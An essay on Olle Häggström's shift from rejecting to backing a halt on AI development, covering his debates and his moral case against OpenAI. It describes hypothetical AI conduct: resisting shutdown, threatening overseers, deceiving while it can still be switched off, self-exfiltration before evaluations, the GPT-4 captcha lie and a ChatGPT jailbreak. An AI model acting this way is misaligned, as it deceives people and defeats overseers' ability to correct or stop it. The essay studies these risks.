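# Olle Häggström's change of mind on halting AI development

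## What did Häggström say about AI risk before ChatGPT?

Olle Häggström (born 1967) is a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He has warned for more than a decade that artificial intelligence (AI) may wipe out humanity. In 2021 he still advised his readers to give up the idea of halting AI development, but since 2023 he has argued that the leading AI companies must be stopped.

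His own research is in probability theory, on Markov chains and on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2004. He also debates publicly in newspapers and on his blog *Häggström hävdar* ("Häggström contends"), and has written against climate change denial, creationist misuse of mathematics and postmodern attacks on science. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*, an otherwise hostile review of his 2016 book, praises those refutations as decisive.

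### Here Be Dragons

That book, *Here Be Dragons* (2016), is about dangerous technologies in general. Häggström wrote it against the belief that scientific and technical progress is our salvation, and the more of it the better. He argues that coming technologies may bring enormous benefits but may also kill everyone, so societies should find out what lies ahead before they rush into it. One of the ten chapters, "Computer revolution", is about AI. Others cover the climate, human enhancement, nanotechnology, scientific method and the puzzling absence of extraterrestrials.

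The common thread is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Häggström instead takes a Bayesian approach, treating probability as a degree of belief and reasoning from known facts. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, praised this approach in his review of the book and agreed that uncertain results can still guide decisions. His praise deserves somewhat less weight because the book discusses several of his papers, as he discloses, and because he and Häggström ran a guest programme on existential risk in Gothenburg the following year.

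Häggström thought that machines as intelligent as people might well arrive this century, and suspected that people would then lose control of them. He conceded that most experts dismissed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves its own design and each new version is better at improving the next. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) pointed to this concession in his review of *Here Be Dragons* for *Filosofisk tidskrift*. Häggström replied on his blog on 13 April 2016 that most of these experts, in computer science, mathematics and physics, had never thought seriously about the question. If he was right, their dismissal is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, but readers then have few informed opinions to rely on either way.

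The chapter's central section, 4.5, discusses the goals of a superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field. In one of the book's scenarios, a machine is given a goal that sounds kind, to maximise the happiness in the universe. It calculates that sentient beings are happy less than half the time, so the total is negative, and exterminates them all to bring the total up to zero.

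A book about disasters of unlimited size is open to the objection that any tiny probability, multiplied by a large enough loss, outweighs everything else. Pascal's wager has this structure, with the mere possibility of infinite reward making belief in God the rational bet. Häggström spent several pages distinguishing his reasoning from this argument, but Debunking Denialism argued that he relies on it implicitly throughout the book.

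He did feel its pull. He took up the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought that the death of everyone is far worse than the death of 99 per cent, because only the death of everyone cancels all later generations. Should people today then spend nearly all they have on lowering the risk? Bergström reads him as inclined to say yes and also as recoiling from it, since living people would have to give up so much. (He later came to doubt arguments from future generations.)

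Häggström's argument about AI did not depend on tiny probabilities, as Pascal-style arguments do. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to two critics, he put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a hundred years near the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested. He added that he dislikes the word "nonzero" in this context because people hear it as "very small".

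In 2016, Häggström mostly recommended research. Bergström takes the book's main message to be that such risks need much more study. Häggström also wanted funding bodies to consider a discovery's possible effects on the world as well as the quality of the science, and he favoured research on colonising other planets as a form of insurance. He considered deliberate messages to extraterrestrials irresponsible and suggested that it may be better to suppress certain dangerous research. But Bergström, who goes through the AI chapter with page references, reports no proposal to stop AI research, and neither does Sandberg.

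Häggström was already alarmed in 2016, but he did not yet demand a stop to AI development. People who contrast *Here Be Dragons* with his later writing tend to call it measured, which fits its method and what he asked for, but not its language. The publisher's summary likens the prevailing attitude to technology to "running blindfold and at full speed into a minefield". Häggström himself called it "negligence bordering on insanity" to fund science with no thought for humanity's future, and thought it dreadfully naive to expect people to control a superintelligence.

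### What a superintelligent machine would want

Section 4.5 draws on a theory that Häggström calls the Omohundro–Bostrom framework, after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to other goals. The framework combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that capable agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources.

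Bostrom's stock example is a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't rule that goal out. The machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It would also have a reason to improve itself, because a smarter version would make more. Paperclips take matter and energy, so it would have a reason to acquire both, including from human bodies and cities. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), a podcast interview, Häggström discussed deception as another means to such a goal, since the machine benefits from looking harmless as long as people can still switch it off. A machine built to make postage stamps would have nearly all the same reasons to do these things.

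Bergström did not believe much of this. He objected that a robot only obeys its program. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, might pick a move that nobody had played before, but he doubted it could come up with something really new, like poisoning Kasparov's coffee. Häggström dealt with an older form of this objection in his 2021 book *Tänkande maskiner* (*Thinking Machines*). Ada Lovelace had argued in the nineteenth century that a machine cannot create anything, since all it does depends on its instructions. Alan Turing replied that by this standard people create nothing either, since all they do depends on their genes, upbringing and surroundings. Turing's reply seems right, and Bergström partly concedes the point by granting that Deep Blue might find a new move.

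Bergström's objection about the plug is better. Häggström had suggested that a superintelligence could stop people from disconnecting it by threatening them with terrible punishments. Bergström answered that the threats are empty once the machine is unplugged, and that a prisoner can be far more intelligent than the guard and still be stuck in the cell. But a threat can deter people from pulling the plug in the first place, and a machine that had made arrangements elsewhere could carry it out afterwards. Still, the two theses imply only that the machine would have a motive to escape, not that it could, and the prisoner comparison is a fair reminder of this.

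Häggström also looked for weaknesses in the theory himself. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), his paper in the journal *Foresight*, examines four challenges. One is self-reference. A machine whose final goal is to make itself stupid cannot both achieve the goal and stay superintelligent, so the claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence needs exceptions. Another comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. If the world is nothing but arrangements of particles, a final goal has to rank those arrangements, and it is hard to see how anyone would write down a ranking that captures what people care about. In *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018), Häggström had described Tegmark's paper on this problem and one by Omohundro as cornerstones of section 4.5.

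He also considered moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, which a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover and obey. He noted too that humans are intelligent but often cannot say what their final goals are, or whether they have any. Häggström concluded that the framework was tentative, but that it was the only one available for predicting the goals of such machines. In the paper's acknowledgements, he thanked Bergström, among others, for advice.

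### The Müller–Cannon exchange

Two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attacked the framework from another side. They reduced the standard case for AI risk to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
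3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept each premise on its own terms, but object that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon first try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" only to mean general intelligence. A machine with general intelligence can do what people do, which includes questioning whether their goals are any good. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could think it over and stop. On this reading, the second premise looks false.

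Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. Chess programs have superhuman amounts of it but threaten nobody, because they process only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the electricity supply, its opponents and its own off switch. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could do this would be unable to question its goal. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They find it arbitrary that believers in the risk argument let it conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

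Häggström, whom Müller and Cannon thank for comments on an earlier draft, answered that the argument for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He considered four possibilities they had listed: a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but not do it, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the result. He rejected the first because an inability to reflect contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goal is simply whatever it acts towards. On the second, he thought a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though how often may depend on its design. His substantive argument concerned the third possibility, that it reflects on its goals but never revises them.

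A machine deciding whether another goal would be better has to judge by the goal it already has. A paperclip machine considering a switch to ecosystem preservation therefore compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and nearly always keeps its goal. Häggström allowed for exceptions. Suppose a stronger machine offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, if the paperclip machine switches to preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. The paperclip machine would then switch, because switching leads to more paperclips.

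He made much the same argument about the Go program. It can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but it won't conclude that killing all humans has negative utility, because its utility is games won, and by that measure the statement is false. Higher intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, so no one expects a superintelligence to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

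Häggström granted that all this changes if "negative utility" has an objective meaning, but pointed out that this requires three things to be true at once: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and was sceptical of it. He also admitted that his own defence was somewhat circular, since it assumes stable final goals, which the Tall Order would rule out. Even if the Tall Order were true, it would not guarantee anyone's safety. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might turn human brains into some material that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

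Häggström has the stronger argument here. An agent can consider ever more ways to reach its goal without finding a reason to drop it. But he showed only that a machine with a fixed final goal would usually keep it, which leaves open whether the machines people build will have such goals. And since he allowed the Tall Order some probability, his stated conclusion is only that the risk is above zero. That is close to the position of Müller and Cannon, who end by saying that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating. Häggström referred readers to *Tänkande maskiner* for his figure of about 10 per cent.

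### The advice against a halt

Häggström published *Tänkande maskiner* in Swedish in the spring of 2021. He looked back on its positions in *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (Fri Tanke, 2023), the afterword to a later edition. He had defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with all the abilities that underlie human intelligence, each at human level or higher. He wrote in 2021 that AGI might take a few decades, or a century or more. In a 2020 poll, employees of the AI company OpenAI gave a median guess of 15 years, and he thought it unwise to dismiss their view altogether.

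Häggström was cautiously optimistic about AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that fit human values. He placed most hope in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's programme, in which a machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out unsure what these are and learns about them only by observing how people behave. Unlike the paperclip machine, it therefore has some reason to accept correction. Häggström said nothing in the book about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. He later called the omission something of a misjudgement, since this became the most important alignment method in practice.

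Häggström was already worried that competing companies might neglect safety to be first. He also wrote that the world stood on the brink of what could become a very dangerous arms race in autonomous weapons, in a passage that his publisher Fri Tanke (2021) released as part of a sample.

In the last chapter he acknowledged that these scenarios might tempt readers to call for a halt to AI development, but he told them to drop the idea. He translated the passage into English in *More on OpenAI and the race towards the AI precipice* (2023), the blog post in which he withdrew the advice. His reasons were pragmatic. He wrote that it "still seems highly unclear" whether the prospects outweighed the risks, but the incentives to carry on were so strong that he considered a halt highly unrealistic unless civilisation collapsed. Anyone who kept pushing for one would be "in opposition to an entire world".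 He thought it made more sense to accept that development would continue and to look for ways of influencing its direction.

Häggström was advising people worried about AI on where to direct their effort. He was not saying that a government should refuse a halt if it could achieve one. His advice depended on his judgements that a halt was unachievable and that efforts to steer AI, including Russell's programme, had a decent chance of succeeding before AGI arrived.

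## When and why did he change his mind about halting AI development?

Häggström gradually came to support the idea of halting AI development during 2022, first raised it publicly that December, and withdrew his old advice in writing on 1 March 2023. OpenAI did not release its language model GPT-4 until 14 March, so the release did not cause his change of mind, though it did hasten his campaigning.

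### The winter of 2022–2023

The evidence for the earliest part of this chronology is Häggström's own recollection. In the Fri Tanke afterword to *Tänkande maskiner*, which he finished in September 2023, he wrote that during 2022 he began to suspect that AI was approaching an emergency and that he had to reconsider. He added that a few colleagues in alignment circles were cautiously voicing similar thoughts.

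Häggström did not mention halting AI development in his blog post of 29 November 2022, *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022). He recommended a talk by Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had taken leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on safety at OpenAI. The talk, which Aaronson outlined on his own blog in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, covered the growth of AI systems, the branches of the safety movement and the main approaches to alignment. Häggström wrote that none of his own overview lectures had come close to it. In a comment under the post on 6 January 2023, he told an anonymous critic that the alignment community was "catastrophically short-staffed" for its task and had no time to answer every poorly informed objection. Two months later he gave the precarious state of technical safety work as a reason to reconsider a halt.

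OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT the day after the Aaronson post. Häggström later rated it a smaller technical advance than GPT-4, since it was mainly an easier way to use an existing language model. In a YouTube lecture on 16 December, he used the example of a user who had asked ChatGPT for a poem about how to hot-wire a car. ChatGPT refused, because OpenAI had trained it not to help with crime. The user replied that it was supposed to write the poem and skip the warnings, and it did so. Häggström thought society could live with such lapses for now, but he worried about what they implied for the control of far more capable systems.

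In the same lecture he openly discussed halting AI development. In the Fri Tanke afterword, he recalled being nervous about looking like a neo-Luddite until the AI forecaster Katja Grace published a long essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a week after the lecture. His relief at having company suggests that his own 2021 warning about opposing an entire world had influenced him too.

In February 2023 he debated OpenAI's part in the race towards AGI in the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, and he later cited the exchange as a further sign of his shift.

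### The retraction of 1 March

Häggström began his post of 1 March by quoting a passage that advised dropping the idea of a halt. He called the passage "misguided" and the book it came from otherwise fairly reasonable, then revealed that the book was his own. Most of the rest of the post was about OpenAI's newly published plan for AGI.

His new position was cautious. He still considered it "a precarious undertaking" to slow AI down by law or by other means, not least because of the race between countries. But he now found the risks so alarming, and technical solutions so uncertain, that he thought it too dangerous for humanity to keep ruling out regulation as a way of gaining time. He wrote of halting or at least slowing AI development, or parts of it, as an option to reconsider, but did not yet demand that anyone stop.

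By March 2023 he was still doubtful about a halt, but he had lost much of his confidence in the alternative, steering AI development. In the afterword he explained that slowing AI against market forces and international competition looked enormously difficult, and so did aligning it in time. Humanity had to manage at least one of them to avoid gambling with its existence, so he thought it increasingly irrational to dismiss either as too hard to attempt.

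A toy calculation shows why this works even if a halt is no more likely than before. Let *p* be the chance of solving alignment in time and *q* the chance of stopping AI development, and suppose that humanity survives if either succeeds. If the two are independent, the chance of survival is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so each percentage point added to *q* adds 1 − *p* points to it. If *p* falls from 80 to 30 per cent, that gain rises from 0.2 to 0.7 points, and work towards a halt becomes three and a half times as valuable only because alignment looks less likely to be solved in time. These figures are invented. The two chances are also not really independent, since a halt would give alignment researchers more time, and this makes the case for a halt stronger. But the calculation leaves out the downsides of a halt, including the loss of benefits from AI, which could be very large, as Häggström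 has always stressed.

In a later post, Häggström also pointed out that pessimism about a halt can be self-fulfilling, because collective restraint is mostly a social matter and depends partly on whether people believe it can succeed. A company or country that expects its rivals to carry on has less reason to hold back. Telling worried readers that a halt is hopeless, as he had done in 2021, therefore makes one slightly less likely.

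In the afterword, Häggström explicitly revised his old advice. He quoted the passage about opposing an entire world, along with an earlier one in which he had called the emergency-brake reaction understandable but completely unrealistic. He then wrote that the emergency brake was now on both the public agenda and his own agenda in a way he could not have imagined in 2021. He had been wrong to think that supporters of a halt would be opposing an entire world. He conceded much less about whether a halt was realistic, and the companies had in fact carried on.

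His theory of AI goals stayed the same. He still relied on the Omohundro–Bostrom framework, and the afterword extends it to new cases.

### Why he trusted technical safety work less

Häggström detailed what was wrong with the technical solutions in the afterword, not in the post of 1 March. He also admitted there that he had gone from cautious optimism to worry. Some of the research he cited in the afterword came out after March, so it is partly a defence of a decision he had already made.

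Häggström now suspected that Stuart Russell's programme, which had been his main hope in 2021, was a new form of the old approach. Russell's machine would still maximise a fixed quantity: how well the world matches the preferences stored in human brains, with a penalty for getting at those preferences in forbidden ways, such as surgery. Its designers would still have to specify a goal without loopholes, which was the difficulty Russell had set out to avoid.

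Häggström granted that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model behave well 99 times out of 100. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but a system able to take over the world must refrain from doing so every time. The method also depends on people's ability to judge the answers. If a future model writes a 100,000-line program, a human rater cannot tell whether it contains a hidden trap. The training may then teach the model to break rules only where nobody will notice.

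He also looked at alternatives. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, had replaced human raters with an automated process based on a written list of principles. Häggström thought this helped with the problem that raters can be fooled, but left other fundamental difficulties. Other researchers were trying to work out what happens inside the networks, and had found a unit in the older model GPT-2 that responds to many things connected with Canada. He considered such progress modest compared with what remained unknown.

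Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP to impossible. Häggström placed alignment at least around the middle, but conceded that he could not be sure. The scale also changed his view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of alignment research. Until early 2023 he had agreed with those who found Yudkowsky's pessimism needlessly demoralising. He now thought that if nobody knows how hard the problem is, people need to hear serious arguments that it is very hard, because false confidence could lead companies to rush ahead.

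These are arguments for caution in general, but Häggström also had a specific argument for halting *training*. Developers normally train a model, test it for dangerous abilities (these tests are called evals), and then release it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had discussed the possibility that a model might copy itself to an outside server on its own initiative. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a sufficiently capable model would have a reason to do this for almost any final goal. But a model that can escape could do so before the evals are run. Its developers would therefore have to know before training that it will not acquire both the ability and the inclination to escape, and nobody understands neural networks well enough to know that. Häggström saw hardly any way to meet this requirement except to refrain from training more powerful models.

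The argument is good, though it makes training sound like a single step. Developers can test a model at intervals during training and may catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. That helps only if the tests are good and the model behaves as usual when tested, and Häggström doubted both.

### The Ny Teknik article and the open letters

On 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4, Häggström published an article in the magazine *Ny Teknik*. Its headline was that we cannot take for granted that we will survive an inadequately secured GPT-5. He reproduced the opening on his blog. He argued that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence and are now handing that intelligence over to machines. He wrote that discrimination, disinformation and spam are risks that need attention, but ranked the arrival of AGI far above them. In his view, AGI will be the best thing that has ever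 happened to us if its values match ours, and will probably be our end if they don't. He added that an AI would not need robots to take over, and explained in the afterword that it could use people instead, by persuading, paying or threatening them.

The article brought him many interview requests, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with existential risk, brought many more. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was dated 22 March. Its signatories called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They included Häggström, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

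Kerpner (2023) asked him in *The expert's alarm* why the appeal had come now. Häggström answered that GPT-4 was a great leap towards AGI, and that companies were under pressure to release products before they were safe. OpenAI had said that it would eventually slow down when it came dangerously close to AGI, and he said the signatories thought that time had come. As a sign of danger, he described a test in which GPT-4 had to get past a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It offered a person money to solve the puzzle and, when asked whether it was a robot, answered that it was visually impaired.

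He had little faith in the pause itself. "But of course a pause is not enough," he said in late March, in an interview for *AI*, an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal. The aim was to draw attention to the issue and persuade the right people to stop so that legislation could catch up. In the afterword he went further and called the six-month proposal something of a red herring, since most signatories knew that it was neither realistic nor sufficient. He wrote this after the companies had ignored the letter, but the March interview shows that he already held much the same view. Still, he had signed a demand that he did not expect anyone to meet, and readers of the letter could not have known that.

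GU Journal also reported that he agreed with Yudkowsky's call for an international agreement to ban this kind of research indefinitely. On 1 March he had only declined to rule out regulation. GPT-4 was released between the two statements. It did not change his mind about halting, but it may well have affected how strict a restriction he called for.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in California published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström signed this too, and wrote in the afterword that it could serve as a summary of his book. The first five signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. After that, he argued, nobody could dismiss existential risk from AI as the concern of marginal figures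 who don't understand the technology. He was right, but the statement does not mention a halt, and three of its first five signatories were running the companies he wanted to stop.

### The Swedish opposition

In an op-ed in *Göteborgs-Posten*, Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI at Chalmers, and her co-authors accused Häggström of scaremongering. She said in GU Journal that ChatGPT was impressive but nowhere near general intelligence, and that its fluency came from enormous amounts of text and from the many people, usually in low-wage countries, who had rated its answers. She saw no evidence that language models were conscious or wanted to replace humans, and no guarantee that a larger network would become superintelligent. She was more worried about fraud, fake information, political influence campaigns and energy use.

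Some of this misses Häggström's argument. In his theory, a machine is dangerous if it has a goal that people happen to obstruct, even if it isn't conscious and has no wish to replace anyone. Johansson's point about larger networks is stronger, and Häggström accepted it, telling the same magazine that AI might have hidden limitations. They disagreed about what to do under that uncertainty. She wanted attention on harms that were already visible, while he thought a real chance of extinction had to come first.

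This was a local instance of a wider quarrel between the AI ethics community, which deals mostly with present harms, and the AI safety community. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalled Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other". In the afterword, discussing an editorial in *Nature*, Häggström answered that people may reasonably stop discussing extinction if there is no such risk, but that they first have to show there is none.

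He replied at greatest length to people who deny that language models have any intelligence. Häggström (2023) went through seven common arguments for that view in *Are large language models intelligent?* and objected that each would also rule out intelligence in humans. Three colleagues had stressed in an op-ed that the models are matrix multiplication with statistically chosen coefficients. He answered that his own brain consists of atoms, none of which is intelligent. Another argument was that a model only predicts the next word. He replied that this confuses what the model was trained for with what it does, and gave the example that evolution "trained" humans to have offspring, but a road safety adviser who recommends seat belts is not merely trying to procreate.

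These replies work well against the claim that language models have zero intelligence, but they do little to answer Johansson, who said only that ChatGPT was far from *general* intelligence. Her objection was about degree, and Häggström noted that a model's blunders may show a difference of degree.

Mathias Sundin, an entrepreneur and former member of parliament, did make the stronger claim, writing in an April 2023 exchange with Häggström in *Aftonbladet* that GPT-4 was not intelligent, "not even a little". He objected to the pause mainly on political grounds. According to FUF's *Debattörer oeniga om riskerna med AI-utvecklingen*, a summary of the exchange, he argued that democratic countries were ahead and that a pause would give China, Russia and other hostile actors a chance to catch up. He also asked which breakthroughs might never happen if people held the technology back.

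Häggström replied that such talk could fuel the race, and that it was prejudiced to assume Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. This answer is weak because he offered no evidence that they would cooperate, and he had himself named international competition as a main obstacle to a halt. He gave a better answer in the afterword, where he judged that the leading Chinese companies lacked the resources to overtake the American ones for at least the next few years. If so, a six-month pause would have risked little, though an indefinite ban would still need China's agreement.

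Sundin put the risk that AGI destroys humanity at 0 per cent, and explained on Twitter that he expected humanity to prevent it. Häggström remarked that he was working for that outcome, and that people were unlikely to prevent a danger they denied. He was much ruder on his blog, where he compared Sundin to climate change deniers and creationists and brought up his lack of academic qualifications.

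Adam Wickberg of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm raised a different objection in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (2023). He argued that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. On this view, warnings like Häggström's advertise the companies' products by making them seem immensely powerful.

Häggström did not answer Wickberg by name in the afterword, but in a footnote he addressed the related claim that executives feign concern about extinction to distract politicians and the public. He called it a far-fetched conspiracy theory, obviously wrong to anyone who knows these companies, but this was more assertion than argument. He made a better point two years later, when he noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked openly about extinction until November 2023 and then went very quiet. Häggström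 (2025) wondered whether Altman had realised that such talk might be bad for business. If so, Wickberg was wrong about who profits. Even if a warning is useful to a company, it can still be true, and Häggström was asking for the companies to be stopped, which fits poorly with the idea that he was advertising them.

Despite their differences, Häggström and Johansson agreed that AI needed legislation, and both told GU Journal that they had never spoken to so many journalists. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), which Johansson co-wrote, proposes that an elite outside party politics leads the Swedish debate while politicians stay relatively silent.

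Governments abroad had begun to react. In the week of 2 November 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and countries including the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Häggström gave the two open letters some of the credit for making such language politically possible. The letters may have helped, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had put AI in the news at the same time, and he didn't offer a way to separate the effects. He also noted that the order and the declaration were statements of intent with no binding rules, and worried that the change was still too slow to avert a catastrophe.

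## What is his moral case against OpenAI and its rivals?

Häggström accuses the leading AI companies of risking everyone's life without permission, for benefits that do not justify the risk. He began making this case in early 2023, in comments on OpenAI's announcements, and posted a full ethical argument in August 2025.

### From ExxonMobil to Sam Altman

On 24 February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which Sam Altman explained why the company was in the race to AGI and how it meant to handle the dangers. In the post that withdrew his old advice, Häggström wrote that his first reaction was almost identical to that of the blogger Scott Alexander, so he quoted Alexander's words. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) had imagined a statement in which the oil company ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change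 becomes a real threat, but says it will keep pumping oil until then.

Alexander saw a weakness in his own analogy, because every extra half degree of warming does harm, whereas chatbots may be harmless until AI passes some dangerous level. He answered that even harmless chatbots leave less time for alignment research, because they speed up the whole field. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters were overreacting.

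OpenAI had argued that gradual releases give society time to adapt. Alexander replied that a company acting on this argument would release one model and wait until people had adapted before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander still ended by welcoming OpenAI's statement and hoping to hold the company to it. Häggström urged his readers to study the whole discussion but reproduced only its harsh opening.

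His tone hardened over the following months. On 28 March he posted a half-hour video lecture comparing OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He expected criticism for the comparison but called it apt. In May he wrote an article for the Swedish magazine *Kvartal* under the headline "OpenAI's CEO speaks with a forked tongue". Altman had just testified earnestly before the US Senate about the risks of AI and OpenAI's responsible conduct. Häggström contrasted this testimony with Altman's remark on a 2015 panel that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. He thought the remark described OpenAI's business at least as well as the testimony did, because the company kept trying and failing to stop its models from producing racist statements and instructions for crimes, and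 released them anyway.

The charge of double talk is only partly convincing. A quip from before OpenAI existed is weak evidence of what Altman believed eight years later, and he spoke of grave dangers on both occasions. A better complaint, which doesn't depend on the quip, is that OpenAI's conduct doesn't match his words.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Häggström found this alarming, because governments might have little time left to step in. That July Altman tweeted that a new model had finished a coding project for him in five minutes and that he was not sure how he felt about it. Häggström called him a creep and wrote that if Altman had doubts, "the right way is to NOT BUILD THAT GODDAMN MACHINE!" He repeated the outburst on his blog on 1 August, in a disappointed review of a biography of Altman. Six days later he introduced his new paper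 as a longer and more polished statement of the same opinion.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström had already raised the paper's question in December 2023. In the abstract of an online talk, Chalmers University of Technology's *AI Ethics with Olle Häggström* (2023), he asked whether it is defensible to take part in a race that many participants consider an existential risk.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with you and your two closest relatives in the back of a taxi. A drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. You say no, of course. Häggström then turns to Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He points to three differences that he thinks strengthen Altman's duty to hold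 back: nobody knows the probability of disaster, the possible good and harm are both vastly larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask the people he puts at risk.

The size of the stakes does not clearly support that conclusion. Five minutes is a trivial gain, but patients sensibly accept a 1 per cent risk of dying in an operation that may cure them. If advanced AI could end poverty or most disease, developing it would seem more like having the operation than making the jump. Häggström could answer that holding back GPT-5 only postpones such benefits, which makes the choice more like risking death to gain five minutes.

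Häggström finds one historical precedent for risking everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model while saying that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed more research.

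The similarity is striking, but Häggström dates the physicists' report to 1946, a year after the test. Its last sentence doesn't prove that they still had such doubts when the test went ahead.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Häggström points out that nobody can avoid all risk, since even crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 10<sup>−30</sup>. But with 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

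He takes this figure seriously but doesn't base his case on it. The calculation comes close to Pascal's wager, and decision theorists still disagree about whether such reasoning is valid.

Counting future generations makes the problem worse. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people may yet live on Earth, which raises the 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion. On some of his estimates for a humanity that has spread through space, even a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> gives trillions of expected deaths. Taking such figures literally would rule out even everyday actions like crossing a street.

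Häggström reports a second change of mind here, about longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Parfit's argument from later generations had impressed him in *Here Be Dragons*, and he still thinks longtermism has a lot going for it. But he now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, a change more in his argument than in his values. Why discuss people a million years from now, he asks, when AI threatens to kill you and your family by 2030? If only living people count, however, the benefits that today's old and sick would lose through a delay weigh more heavily against a halt.

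Häggström borrows a term from Scott Aaronson to discuss where the limit should lie. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (2023) defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent. Häggström instead uses the term for the risk of extinction someone would accept in return for continued AI development. He does not give his own number, saying only that it is far above 10<sup>−30</sup> and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

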